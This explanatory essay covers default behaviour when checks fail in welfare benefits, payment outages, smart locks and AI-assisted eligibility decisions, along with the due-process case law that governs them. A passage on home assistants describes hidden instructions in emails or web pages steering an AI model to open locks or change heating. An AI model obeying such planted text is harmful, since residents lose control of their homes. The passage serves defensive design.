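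*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) describes a randomised rollout of fingerprint checks for subsidised food in Jharkhand, among about 15 million people. Ration shops received machines that compared customers' fingerprints with India's national identity database. Where the machines were working online, a household could generally collect its grain only if at least one member had an identity number linked to its ration card.

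The requirement by itself did not reduce leakage. The average household spent slightly more time and made slightly more wasted trips collecting its rations. The most poorly documented households, which had not linked an identity number to their ration card before the rollout, received about 10% less food by value.

A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not how much rice the shopkeeper handed over. If shopkeepers steal mostly by giving real customers less than they are owed, checking those customers' identity won't stop the theft. Before an office makes entitled people pass a new check, it needs to know which kind of loss the check is meant to prevent.

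Jharkhand later started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If a shop had recorded fewer sales than its deliveries allowed, the state assumed that the unsold grain was still in stock and sent less. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food that households received. At some shops, the grain that should have been in stock had already been diverted, so customers bore part of the shortage. This second change was not randomised in the same way, so the evidence on it is weaker.

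From July 2025 India's national government also required face recognition for take-home food rations, which childcare centres distribute to pregnant women, new mothers and families with very young children. A worker photographs the recipient with a phone, and an app compares the picture with the photo on their identity record. Childcare workers have reported failed matches, old phones and weak signals. No randomised study seems to have measured how many entitled women and children the face check turns away, or how much theft it prevents.

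The Jharkhand result is a reason to be cautious about the face check. A face match, like a fingerprint, can confirm that the right woman was present, but not that she received the full ration. The worker at the centre often knows her, so a failed match is weak evidence that she is an impostor. A sensible default would let the worker hand over the food, record why the match failed and have someone review centres with unusually many exceptions. A mistaken handover gives away at most one ration, but if a pregnant woman is wrongly refused, she can't make up for the missed meals by collecting double the following month.

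### Two ways to keep selling food when the cards stop working

The strongest arguments against failing open come from systems that put no limit on what a person could take. A small example occurred in the United States on Saturday 12 October 2013. Americans spend food benefits with a card that works like a debit card. The system that the contractor Xerox used to check the cards' balances failed during a test of backup power, and cardholders in 17 states could not use their cards normally for much of the day.

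Many shops failed closed and refused the cards, so families who had planned to buy food that day had to pay cash or go home without it. Two Walmart stores in Springhill and Mansfield, Louisiana, instead let cardholders buy as much as they liked. The local television station KSLA reported that shoppers emptied shelves. When the system came back in the evening, one shopper had about $700 of groceries and a balance of 49 cents, and people left full trolleys in the aisles.

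Louisiana already had a procedure for such outages. A shop could fill in a paper voucher for up to $50 of purchases per cardholder and claim the money once the system was working again. State officials said that shops which had ignored the limit would have to bear the loss.

Suppose 1,000 cardholders come to a shop during an outage and 100 of them have nothing left on their cards. If the shop refuses everybody, 900 entitled households go without food. If it sets no limit and each of the 100 takes $700 of groceries, it loses $70,000. If it gives each cardholder a $50 voucher instead, the other 900 households can buy enough for a day or two, and the shop loses at most $5,000, or about $5.60 for each entitled household it serves.

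The limit also changes how people behave. A shop with no limit attracts the customers who have the least left on their cards, so the proportion of shoppers who are entitled to what they buy falls while the outage lasts. People have less reason to tell their friends to hurry to a shop for $50 of groceries that will be deducted from their next balance. A voucher does not solve the problem completely, because a person could visit several shops while the central system is down. The card number on each voucher would later reveal this, and the state could deduct the money from future benefits.

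An outage of this kind creates a loss only when somebody spends more than is on their card, since the shop collects the money for other purchases later. The voucher works because the cardholder has already passed a check, the amount is small and the shop has a record of who took it.

### When a new claim needs almost no proof

None of those protections applied to much of the unemployment money the United States paid during the pandemic. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance didn't cover, such as the self-employed. Millions of people had lost their income at once, and state agencies with old computers could not investigate every claim. At first, applicants could certify their own eligibility without documents showing that they had been working. Claims could also be backdated, so a first payment might cover many weeks.

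The US Government Accountability Office (2023), in *Unemployment Insurance*, estimated that fraud across all unemployment programmes totalled $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the roughly $900 billion paid out. The Labor Department's inspector general told Congress in February 2023 that at least $191 billion could have been paid improperly. This figure is higher because it also includes honest mistakes by claimants and agencies.

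A basic comparison of records could have caught much of the fraud. The inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments on claims filed with suspicious email addresses or with the Social Security numbers of people who had died, were in federal prison or had filed in several states. One Social Security number was used to file claims in 40 states, 29 of which paid.

Such losses are far larger than those in the child benefit case. HMRC risks about £160 for each ineligible family during its grace period, and it knows who the family is. A criminal with a list of stolen identities can file thousands of claims, leaving no real claimant to repay the money. States had recovered only about $1.2 billion of fraudulent overpayments by May 2023.

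When identity theft leads to a false grant, the harm can go beyond the money lost, because the false grant can also cause a false denial. If a criminal has already claimed in the name of a waitress who has lost her job, the state may freeze her genuine claim as a suspected duplicate.

Even so, the fraud estimates do not show that states should have investigated everyone before paying. On the official figures, at least 85% of the money went to claims that were not fraudulent, and many genuine applicants waited weeks or months in 2020 because agencies could not keep up. The overall fraud rate of 11% to 15% also combines claims with very different risks. An applicant whose former employer had reported their wages for years was much more likely to be genuine than one of 50 applicants who gave the same bank account.

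British figures point to the same difference between people an office already knows and people it doesn't. Welfare fraud and error rose sharply during the pandemic. The *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, attributes most of the increase to people who made new claims at that time, and gives a temporary relaxation of checks as the likely cause. The rate of fraud and error had fallen almost to its earlier level by 2025–26. A government answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) puts benefit fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the year ending 2022.

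Continuing a payment is much less risky than starting one. An existing claimant has usually passed an identity check, and the office knows the monthly amount and can set an end date. With a new claim, the office may know only what the applicant has typed into a form. But applying the child benefit approach unchanged to new claims would leave out people who have just lost their income and need help most urgently.

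A capped first payment would help genuine applicants without risking a large sum on each claim. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for $10,000 each in backdated benefit, and 150 of the claims are fraudulent. Paying everyone in full would lose the state $1.5 million. If it instead pays each applicant $300 for the first week and releases the rest after confirming their identity, it loses $45,000 at first, plus whatever gets past the identity check. The 850 genuine applicants can buy food while they wait. A quick search for dead people, prisoners and repeated bank accounts before the first payment would reduce the loss further, but anyone wrongly flagged would need to be able to reach someone who can release the $300 that day.

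## What changes when an AI model makes the decision?

When a lock loses power or a benefits computer loses its link to a tax database, the failure is easy to detect and a default on a fault can take over. But an AI model that makes a mistake usually keeps running. Suppose a language model, a program that reads and writes text, checks a claimant's payslips. One payslip covers two weeks, but the model treats the amount as one week's pay. It therefore calculates double her real income, concludes that she earns too much and drafts a letter ending her food benefit. The server is running and the form is complete, so neither the default on a fault nor the default in doubt applies.

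Simpler programs also fail silently, as the lock with the mistyped fob number did, but a fixed rule often stops with an error when a document is in an unexpected format. A language model will attempt almost anything, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. An office that uses a model therefore needs one that can *abstain*, or decline to decide, and must settle in advance what the claimant receives until someone else decides.

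### Can a model learn when to abstain?

Ordinary training discourages abstention. If a model earns a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, it loses nothing by guessing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should have declined to answer. Results ranged from near perfect on one set of questions to almost no abstentions on the medical set, MediQ. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway, which suggests that better training could help.

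In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. With *c* at 0.8, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 80%. In practice, the scheme was fragile. In a maze with an easy safe exit, a small network soon took the exit every time at every value of *c* from 0.3 up, and almost never took it at 0.1. A benefits model that learned to always take the fallback would send every case to staff.

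The cause was that a model which almost always does the same thing gets almost no signal to change. The researchers therefore trained it to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) × log P(success) + *c* × log P(no error)

The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains towards solving some problems. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a small language model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model answered every problem, it got about 21% right, and the cautious one got about 18% right and 9% wrong and abstained on the other 73%. The cautious model's answers were far more reliable, but at that abstention rate, staff in an office would have to decide nearly three-quarters of the cases themselves.

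Another method trains the model to state its confidence and lets it answer only above a threshold. The penalty is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, so a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. Arora and colleagues got more successes and fewer errors with their own method than with this one. But an accurate confidence score is still useful to a benefits office, which can require more certainty to stop a payment than to continue it.

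Neither method catches an error in a file that looks normal. The Tennessee family's file would have looked like a clear case, even though another family's record had been merged into it. Some of these errors show up in the totals, though. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Amanda Renteria of the non-profit Code for America recommends watching for sharp drops in eligibility. A separate program could do this automatically. If a model normally ends 2% of renewals and one morning ends 9%, the program could hold that day's terminations and keep paying benefits until staff have reviewed them. This works only for errors that affect many families at once, since a mistake that affects three families a week would barely change the total.

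### When is a review better than paying or stopping?

A model that can abstain gives the office three choices: continue the payment, review the case or stop. As before, let *p* be the chance that the person is entitled, *D* the harm of a false denial and *G* the harm of a false grant. Let *R* be the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right and decides at once. Continuing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *G* and stopping has one of *p* × *D*, so a review is better than continuing when *p* is below 1 − *R*/*G*, and better than stopping when *p* is above *R*/*D*. The rule is:

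- continue if *p* > 1 − *R*/*G*
- stop if *p* < *R*/*D*
- review anything in between

With *D* at 100, *G* at 5 and *R* at 1, the office should continue above 0.8, stop below 0.01 and review the rest. If *R* were above about 4.8, review would never be worthwhile, and the office would return to the single threshold of 0.048.

Real reviews take time, and the person either gets paid during the wait or doesn't. Suppose paying someone who isn't entitled does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an entitled person unpaid does 20.

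| What the office does | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without a review | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Reviews and pays meanwhile | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Reviews and pays nothing meanwhile | 3.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Stops without a review | 10.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |

If the person is as likely to be entitled as not, a review without payment does more than four times as much harm as paying. If the money stops while a case waits for a human to review it, the system has failed closed. On these figures, the office should keep paying during a review whenever *p*, the probability that the person is entitled, is above 0.048.

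### What happens when cases arrive faster than staff can review them?

Suppose an office handles 20,000 renewals a month. Its model decides 18,000 and abstains on the other 2,000. Of the people in those cases, 80% are entitled to renewal. Fifteen reviewers can each settle 100 cases a month, so 500 cases are left over every month.

| After | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case | Entitled people waiting | Others waiting |
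|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | 10 days | 400 | 100 |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 2 months | 2,400 | 600 |
| 12 months | 6,000 | 4 months | 4,800 | 1,200 |

If the benefit is $200 a month and payments stop during review, after a year the office is withholding $960,000 a month from entitled people. If payments continue, it is paying $240,000 a month to people who aren't entitled. Hiring five more reviewers would stop the queue growing and cost perhaps $30,000 a month. An office that keeps paying has a good financial reason to hire them, whereas one that stops paying saves money by letting the queue grow.

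The office can shorten the queue by having the model abstain less often, but then more errors go through unnoticed. If 1% of the 18,000 automatic decisions are wrong and half of those are wrongful terminations, 90 households a month already lose their benefit without anyone having questioned the decision.

Queues also grow when people give up waiting and have to call again. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied the phone lines through which Missouri interviews applicants for SNAP, the main American food benefit. Callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and most people who give up have to call again. Standard staffing formulas leave out these repeat calls, so they underestimate how many staff are needed. Nearly half of the state's refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview, and a judge ruled that the state had violated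 applicants' right to due process. No AI model took part in those refusals, but a model that sends thousands of extra cases to the same staff could produce the same result, even if it never refused anyone itself.

### Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people generally could not provide the oversight these policies required, and that the policies made flawed algorithms look acceptable. Later research is more mixed, but it gives little reason to rely on a human reviewer to catch an algorithm's errors.

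The most relevant experiment, in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Caseworkers on their own got 49% right. Others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. They got 76% right when the chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate, and 57% when it was 53% to 73% accurate.

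The caseworkers followed some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones, which the averages don't show. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, so it misled many who would have done well alone. On hard questions, they rejected good advice so often that they scored only 65% even when every suggestion was correct. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Government staff with the file open might do better.

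The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a caseworker can confirm a termination with one click but has to write a paragraph to keep the payment going, more mistaken terminations will go through. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors intervened less on the least accurate recommendations.

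Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found over-reliance on the machine in nine studies and none in four. Over-reliance was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, found that judges often override algorithmic advice and that some of them do better than the algorithm. So experts don't simply approve whatever the machine recommends, but overriding it helps only if they do so in the right cases.

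In the earlier arithmetic, at *p* = 0.5, continuing payment during a review did 1 unit less harm than paying without a review. If reviewers wrongly cut off even 2% of the entitled people they see, that adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm and cancels the advantage.

### What food benefit offices are using now

Several American states have bought AI to find mistakes in SNAP cases. Michigan's tool combines AI with fixed rules to check cases before staff approve them. In its first three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in possible errors, or less than $9 a case (Blake, 2026, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Michigan says a specialist makes every decision, but it hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags a case with no errors. Nevada uses a different product to rank cases by risk, and says no one has been wrongly refused or paid late as a result.

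The financial incentives behind these purchases favour wrongly refusing people. From October 2027, states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom the state refused altogether. The ACLU of Michigan warns in *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter requesting records of the tool, that this gives the state a reason to err towards refusal. If a tool is tuned to lower the error rate, the rate could fall while more families go without food.

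Some older automation avoids this danger by limiting what the program may do alone. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists rule-following bots that federal officials have accepted. In Illinois, one processes a household's regular report if nothing has changed, and passes incomplete reports or reports of changes to a caseworker. It can't stop a case. A Texas bot starts terminations, but only for one-person households when official death records match the case perfectly. *p* is very low in such cases, though a living person wrongly listed as dead would have to notice the letter and object.

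### How AI could prevent wrongful refusals

The same tools can find money that people should be getting. A caseworker may overlook a family's reported rent and pay the family too little. A language model that compares the documents with the calculation could point out the error before the first payment. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated such checks using audited cases. In the simulation, staff cost about seven times as much when they relied only on a statistical model to pick out risky cases as when they also had AI flags showing them where to look.

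That result depends on assumptions about a tool that nobody had tested on real files. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags are right, and that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, compared with 10 for searching one part of a case without help. The advantage held up when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions. The simulation shows how AI might correct payments efficiently, but the audited cases all come from households that were receiving SNAP. Families that the state wrongly refused aren't in the data, so the simulation can't show whether AI would reduce wrongful refusals.

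A second check, on refusals, would fill that gap. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares the reason a California office gave for a contested SNAP decision with the legal rules. An office could run such a check before sending out refusals and return the doubtful ones to a caseworker.

AI may also help people before they reach the office, if it asks enough questions. In June 2026 Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tested models on questions that SNAP applicants and recipients might ask. Models scored 28% on average when they had to answer straight away, 33% when they could search the web but not ask questions, and 53% when they could first ask about the person's circumstances but not search. The best model scored 68% in June when it could do both, and by 12 October the best score was 77%. Someone who gets a wrong answer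 about a deadline may still lose a benefit without any office having refused it.

The safest way to use a model in these systems is to let it approve or continue payments by itself but never refuse anyone. Its mistakes are then false grants, as in the Los Angeles programme that offers extra help to people at risk of homelessness. But criminals would soon learn what kind of application the model approves, so new claims would need a cap like the $300 first payment.

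### How a tenant score hides what it doesn't know

American landlords often use a screening company's score to help decide which applicants to accept. SafeRent's scores ranged from 200 to 800 and came with an instruction to accept or reject the applicant, according to *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024). The scores reflected evictions, credit history and non-rental debts.

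Someone who has never borrowed money has a thin credit file, which contains little evidence for or against them. They may have paid their rent on time for years, but credit files often omit rent payments. If a scoring system treats a thin file like a bad one, it fails closed when evidence is missing, and the landlord can't tell because they see only the score.

SafeRent's score also left out some strong evidence in applicants' favour. Many of those who sued had housing vouchers. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented them, said that a public authority pays an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. At that average, the tenant would pay less than $540 of a $2,000 rent. The firm said that the score did not take vouchers into account and that landlords could not adjust the score.

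SafeRent argued that it wasn't responsible because landlords made the final decision, but the judge refused to dismiss the claims for that reason, Fortune (2024) reported. The company settled for $2.275 million in November 2024, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. For five years, landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). This protects voucher holders until about the end of 2029, but not a recent immigrant with little credit history and no voucher.

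A better scoring system would return no score and report that there was too little history to judge. The landlord could then ask for rent receipts. But the applicant may still lose the flat, because the landlord may let it to someone who already has a score while the applicant looks for receipts. Withholding a score helps here only if landlords consider applications in the order they arrive and hold the flat for a few days.

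### Should an AI assistant be able to open the front door?

People increasingly let AI assistants operate their locks and heating. The same assistant may read emails, calendar invitations and web pages written by strangers, and a language model can't reliably separate its owner's instructions from instructions hidden in that text. Security researchers have shown that such hidden instructions can make an assistant operate devices in a home. A lock operated this way receives a valid command from an authorised account, so it works normally and its failure default doesn't apply. An assistant can also send a valid but harmful command because it misunderstood a resident, for example by turning the heating off in January after the resident mentions saving energy.

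Training makes a model harder to fool, but it can't guarantee that no text will fool it. The same text may also fool a second model that checks the first. The dependable protection is a hard limit in the device, which applies whatever command the assistant sends. A thermostat could reject any setting below 16°C that comes from an assistant, while still accepting one from the dial on the wall. A lock could ignore an assistant's command to open until a resident confirms it on a phone, by responding to a message that the lock's own software generates.

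These limits make the assistant less useful. A resident who can't reach the door or use a phone, for example, may have to ask the assistant aloud to let in a carer. For that resident, the lock could accept the request only during the carer's usual hours, or after the carer has typed a code at the door.

### When one provider's outage stops many services

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, went down at the same time. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). More than 35,000 reports of trouble with ChatGPT came from the United States alone (Tiwari, 2026, *Global AI Blackout*). The companies identified no common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or the services shared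 a hidden dependency.

A second provider is therefore a weaker backup than it looks. Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once about 13 minutes a year. A single two-hour failure that took down both would last about nine times as long.

A default that takes effect when a fault is detected can work for an outage, which is visible, but a change to the provider's model may go unnoticed. If a new version reads one kind of payslip differently, every office that uses it may start making the same mistake on the same day, with no error message. An office can reduce this risk by keeping the old version until it has compared the two on old cases, for as long as the provider still runs it.

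Staff can't take over all the work when the model stops. The office in the earlier example handles about 1,000 renewals each working day, but its reviewers can settle only about 75. A two-day outage would leave them with more than a month's work, on top of the cases they already had. The only default that works at that scale is to keep paying existing claimants and postpone their renewals. New applicants have no payment to continue, so the reviewers should spend those two days on them.

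## What do laws and technical standards require?

When the computer fails, the office can usually choose whether to keep paying existing claimants. Some laws require access to continue until someone has examined the reasons for cutting the person off. Many others only require the operator to plan for failure, and don't specify whether heat or payments should continue.

### Welfare that continues until a hearing

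The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had stopped, or was about to stop, some residents' welfare payments without a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. After the residents sued, the city began to give seven days' notice and let people object in writing, but they still could not argue their case in person until the payments had stopped.

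The Court ruled that the hearing must come before payments stop. Stopping the money during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone searching for food would struggle to challenge a government office. The recipient must learn the reasons, be able to speak and question witnesses, and get a decision from an official who took no part in the original one. When a recipient disputes the office's decision, welfare therefore fails open, meaning that payments continue until the hearing.

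The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating. He also expected offices to respond by investigating new applicants for longer, leaving them destitute while they waited. This objection is serious because a lenient default for people already receiving money can make it harder for others to start receiving it. A small capped first payment would reduce the problem, but the ruling doesn't require one.

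### The three-factor test and the break-even rule

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, provided that the claimant had first seen the reasons and had a chance to reply in writing. It told judges to weigh three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
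- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

This is close to a cost calculation, and the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* restates it with parameters. Let *e* be the chance that an early hearing prevents a wrongful termination, *D* the harm to an entitled person who goes unpaid until a later hearing, and *C* the cost of holding the hearing first, including benefits paid to ineligible people while they wait for it. The early hearing is worthwhile when

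*e* × *D* > *C*

The two sides in the case disagreed widely about the error rate. Claimants who appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration won 58.6% of the time, but officials reversed only 12.2% of all denials. Most of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, which took a median of two months. Excluding reversals at that stage, the rate was 3.3%.

Suppose a year without benefits does 100 units of harm, two months without them does 17, and an early hearing costs the equivalent of 10. If only the people who now pursue their appeals to the end asked for an early hearing, each hearing would prevent about 59 units of harm. If everyone facing termination asked, the average would be about 5, less than a hearing costs. The Court expected most people to ask, since their benefits would continue in the meantime. Whether early hearings are worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many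 people without a good case would ask for one just to keep their benefits coming.

The Court did not make this calculation. It gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair, which favours stopping payment in a close case. It also reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, so a claimant might have savings or be able to get other help. Yet a final decision could take more than a year. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridge family's home had been foreclosed on, their furniture had been repossessed, and they were all sleeping in one bed.

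The majority wanted procedures to suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That approach gives little weight to families like the Eldridges, for whom *D* is largest. Congress later let disability claimants ask for payments to continue during an appeal, so current law is more generous than the constitutional minimum the ruling set.

### Disputed electricity bills

In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the three-factor test to a city utility. Willie and Mary Craft's house had two sets of meters, so they received two bills a month, and the utility cut them off five times in about a year. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, but nobody properly explained how to get the bills reviewed. The utility handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973 but never sent customers a description of how to dispute a bill.

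The Court ruled that, before a cut-off, a customer must have a chance to meet an employee who can correct the bill. In its warning, the utility must tell the customer "where, during which hours of the day, and before whom" they can raise a dispute. The Court thought the risk of error was significant, "given the necessary reliance on computers". It cited a finding that 16% of the complaints New York's regulator investigated had led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. *Termination Procedures and the Due Process Clause as Applied to Municipal Utilities* (Graves, 1980) reproduced the Memphis utility's new notices as guidance for other cities.

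The ruling keeps the supply on only until the utility has considered the dispute. If the bill is correct, the utility can disconnect the home even if the customer cannot pay. The ruling rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds states and bodies "acting under color of state law", as *Constitutional Law-Termination of Utility Services for Nonpayment of Bill Without A Hearing* explains. The Supreme Court had decided in 1974 that a privately owned utility was generally not such a body. Most Americans buy their electricity from private companies, so they depend on state rules, such as bans on cut-offs in dangerous weather.

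### Protection for people who reply within ten days

Federal Medicaid rules require hearings that meet the standards of *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The table compares these rules with those for food benefits. It draws on *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* and *Notice of adverse action*, both from the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), and on the printed Code of Federal Regulations (2025).

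| | Medicaid | Food benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a cut | 10 days, or 5 for probable fraud | At least 10 days |
| To keep benefits during an appeal | Ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect | Ask for a hearing within the notice period |
| After a late request | The state may restore coverage if the request comes within 10 days of the cut | The state must restore benefits if the household had a good reason for the delay |
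| Final deadline for requesting a hearing | Up to 90 days after the state mails the notice | 90 days after the cut |
| If the person loses | The state may recover the cost | The state must claim the money back |

Someone who replies on the 40th day can therefore still get a hearing, but will usually have no benefits while waiting. If the letter takes the five days that Medicaid rules assume, only five of the ten days are left to respond. In a case of probable fraud, the letter could arrive on the day coverage ends. If the post office returns a person's mail with no forwarding address, the state doesn't have to give advance notice.

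In effect, these rules make the system fail open only for people who reply, so they work badly for people who don't receive their mail. A woman who loses Medicaid because the state sent a form to her old address will probably miss the termination notice too, because it goes to the same address. The appeal fails for the same reason as the original request, much as a smart lock's backup fails when it relies on the same battery as the lock.

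Under the food benefit rules, the form for requesting a hearing has a space for the household to say whether it wants its benefits to continue during the appeal. If the household leaves it blank, the state must assume the answer is yes. But this protection ends with the household's certification period, which is the time for which the state has approved its benefits. A household that loses its benefits because a renewal went wrong at the end of that period may get nothing during its appeal.

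The risk of repayment discourages some people from keeping their benefits during an appeal. Suppose a household receives $200 a month and the hearing decision takes the full 60 days that the rules allow. The household will owe $400 if it keeps its benefits and loses. If it gives them up and wins, it will get $400 in back pay, as the State of Oklahoma explains to claimants. For a household with no savings, keeping the benefits is usually the better choice, because it can eat now and repay later. Keeping Medicaid is riskier. The National Health Law Program's *Recoupment Following an Adverse Medicaid Appeal* notes that the state may recover the cost of continued benefits, and one hospital stay can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A sick person who is unsure of winning may therefore give up coverage that the law would have continued.

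A rule could protect people who don't reply by requiring the office to try another way of reaching them before the cut. British suppliers must already do something similar before moving a customer to prepayment without consent.

### Devices that should work offline

The main European standard for smart home devices, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), says that devices should "remain operating and locally functional" when they lose their network connection, and should recover cleanly when power returns after a cut. A thermostat should therefore keep the heating on, and someone at the door should still be able to work a lock. But the provision doesn't specify whether the lock should be open or shut during a power cut.

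The word "should" makes this a recommendation. A manufacturer that doesn't follow it must record a justification, but doesn't have to share the record. The whole standard is also voluntary, according to *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). eeNews Europe's *ETSI guidelines for consumer IoT cybersecurity* reports that future revisions may make the recommendations mandatory.

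A parallel specification from ETSI (2024) gives the more concrete example of a software update, during which a thermostat should keep the home at a reasonable temperature and a smart lock should still lock and unlock. A lock whose app and keypad both stop working for a few minutes during an update falls short of this, unless the thumb turn or a metal key counts. The specification also recommends that a device whose software cannot be updated should be "isolable", meaning that someone can disconnect it from the network without stopping its main function. ETSI's example is a smart fridge that keeps food cold after its touchscreen goes offline. Older thermostats and locks need to be isolable as much as fridges do.

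The only parts of the standard that Britain turned into law in April 2024 were the requirements on passwords, reports of security flaws and the length of support. Those rules don't stop a company from selling a lock that opens only when the company's server is working.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring manufacturers of connected products to "protect the availability of essential and basic functions, also after an incident", where their own risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. The Act treats a manufacturer's server as part of the product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a lock maker's responsibility extends to outages of such a server. It also lists smart door locks among the products that need stricter assessment. The duty to report serious incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.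 Products already on the market by then are exempt from most duties unless someone substantially modifies them.

This duty to consider failure is binding, but it indicates which way to fail only for some products. A heater's essential function is to heat, so the Act favours keeping it on. A lock has two essential functions, letting residents in and keeping strangers out, and in a power cut it may be able to perform only one. Technical standards could settle such questions product by product. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for Operating Systems (OS)* (2025), an early draft of one of the standards supporting the Act, had a target publication date in the second half of 2026.

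The longest outages happen when a company closes. The Act requires a manufacturer that is shutting down to warn its users where possible, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the servers running, so the only reliable protection is a device that works locally.

### What the EU AI Act leaves undefined

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. It also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that monitors a gas network for dangerous pressure would count as a safety component, but one that ranks overdue accounts for disconnection probably wouldn't. The ranking model might instead fall under credit scoring, which the Act lists separately.

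The Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, and suggests "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to achieve this. A human overseer must be able to reverse a system's output or halt the system "in a safe state". These requirements don't specify which way a system should fail. A benefits office could stop its model and either suspend every pending payment or keep paying everyone, and describe either result as safe. The Act doesn't define "fail-safe", which locksmiths and computer scientists use in opposite senses.

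The office's staff also hold the power to reverse a decision. A claimant can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in an adverse decision, but asking does not restart the payment.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for benefits and energy supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as gas appliances. Even then, the Act won't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A scheme like Australia's Robodebt, which used a fixed formula, would probably fall outside it.

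EU data protection law partly fills this gap because it covers decisions by any kind of program. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, but national laws that include safeguards can authorise such decisions.

### National rules on automated decisions

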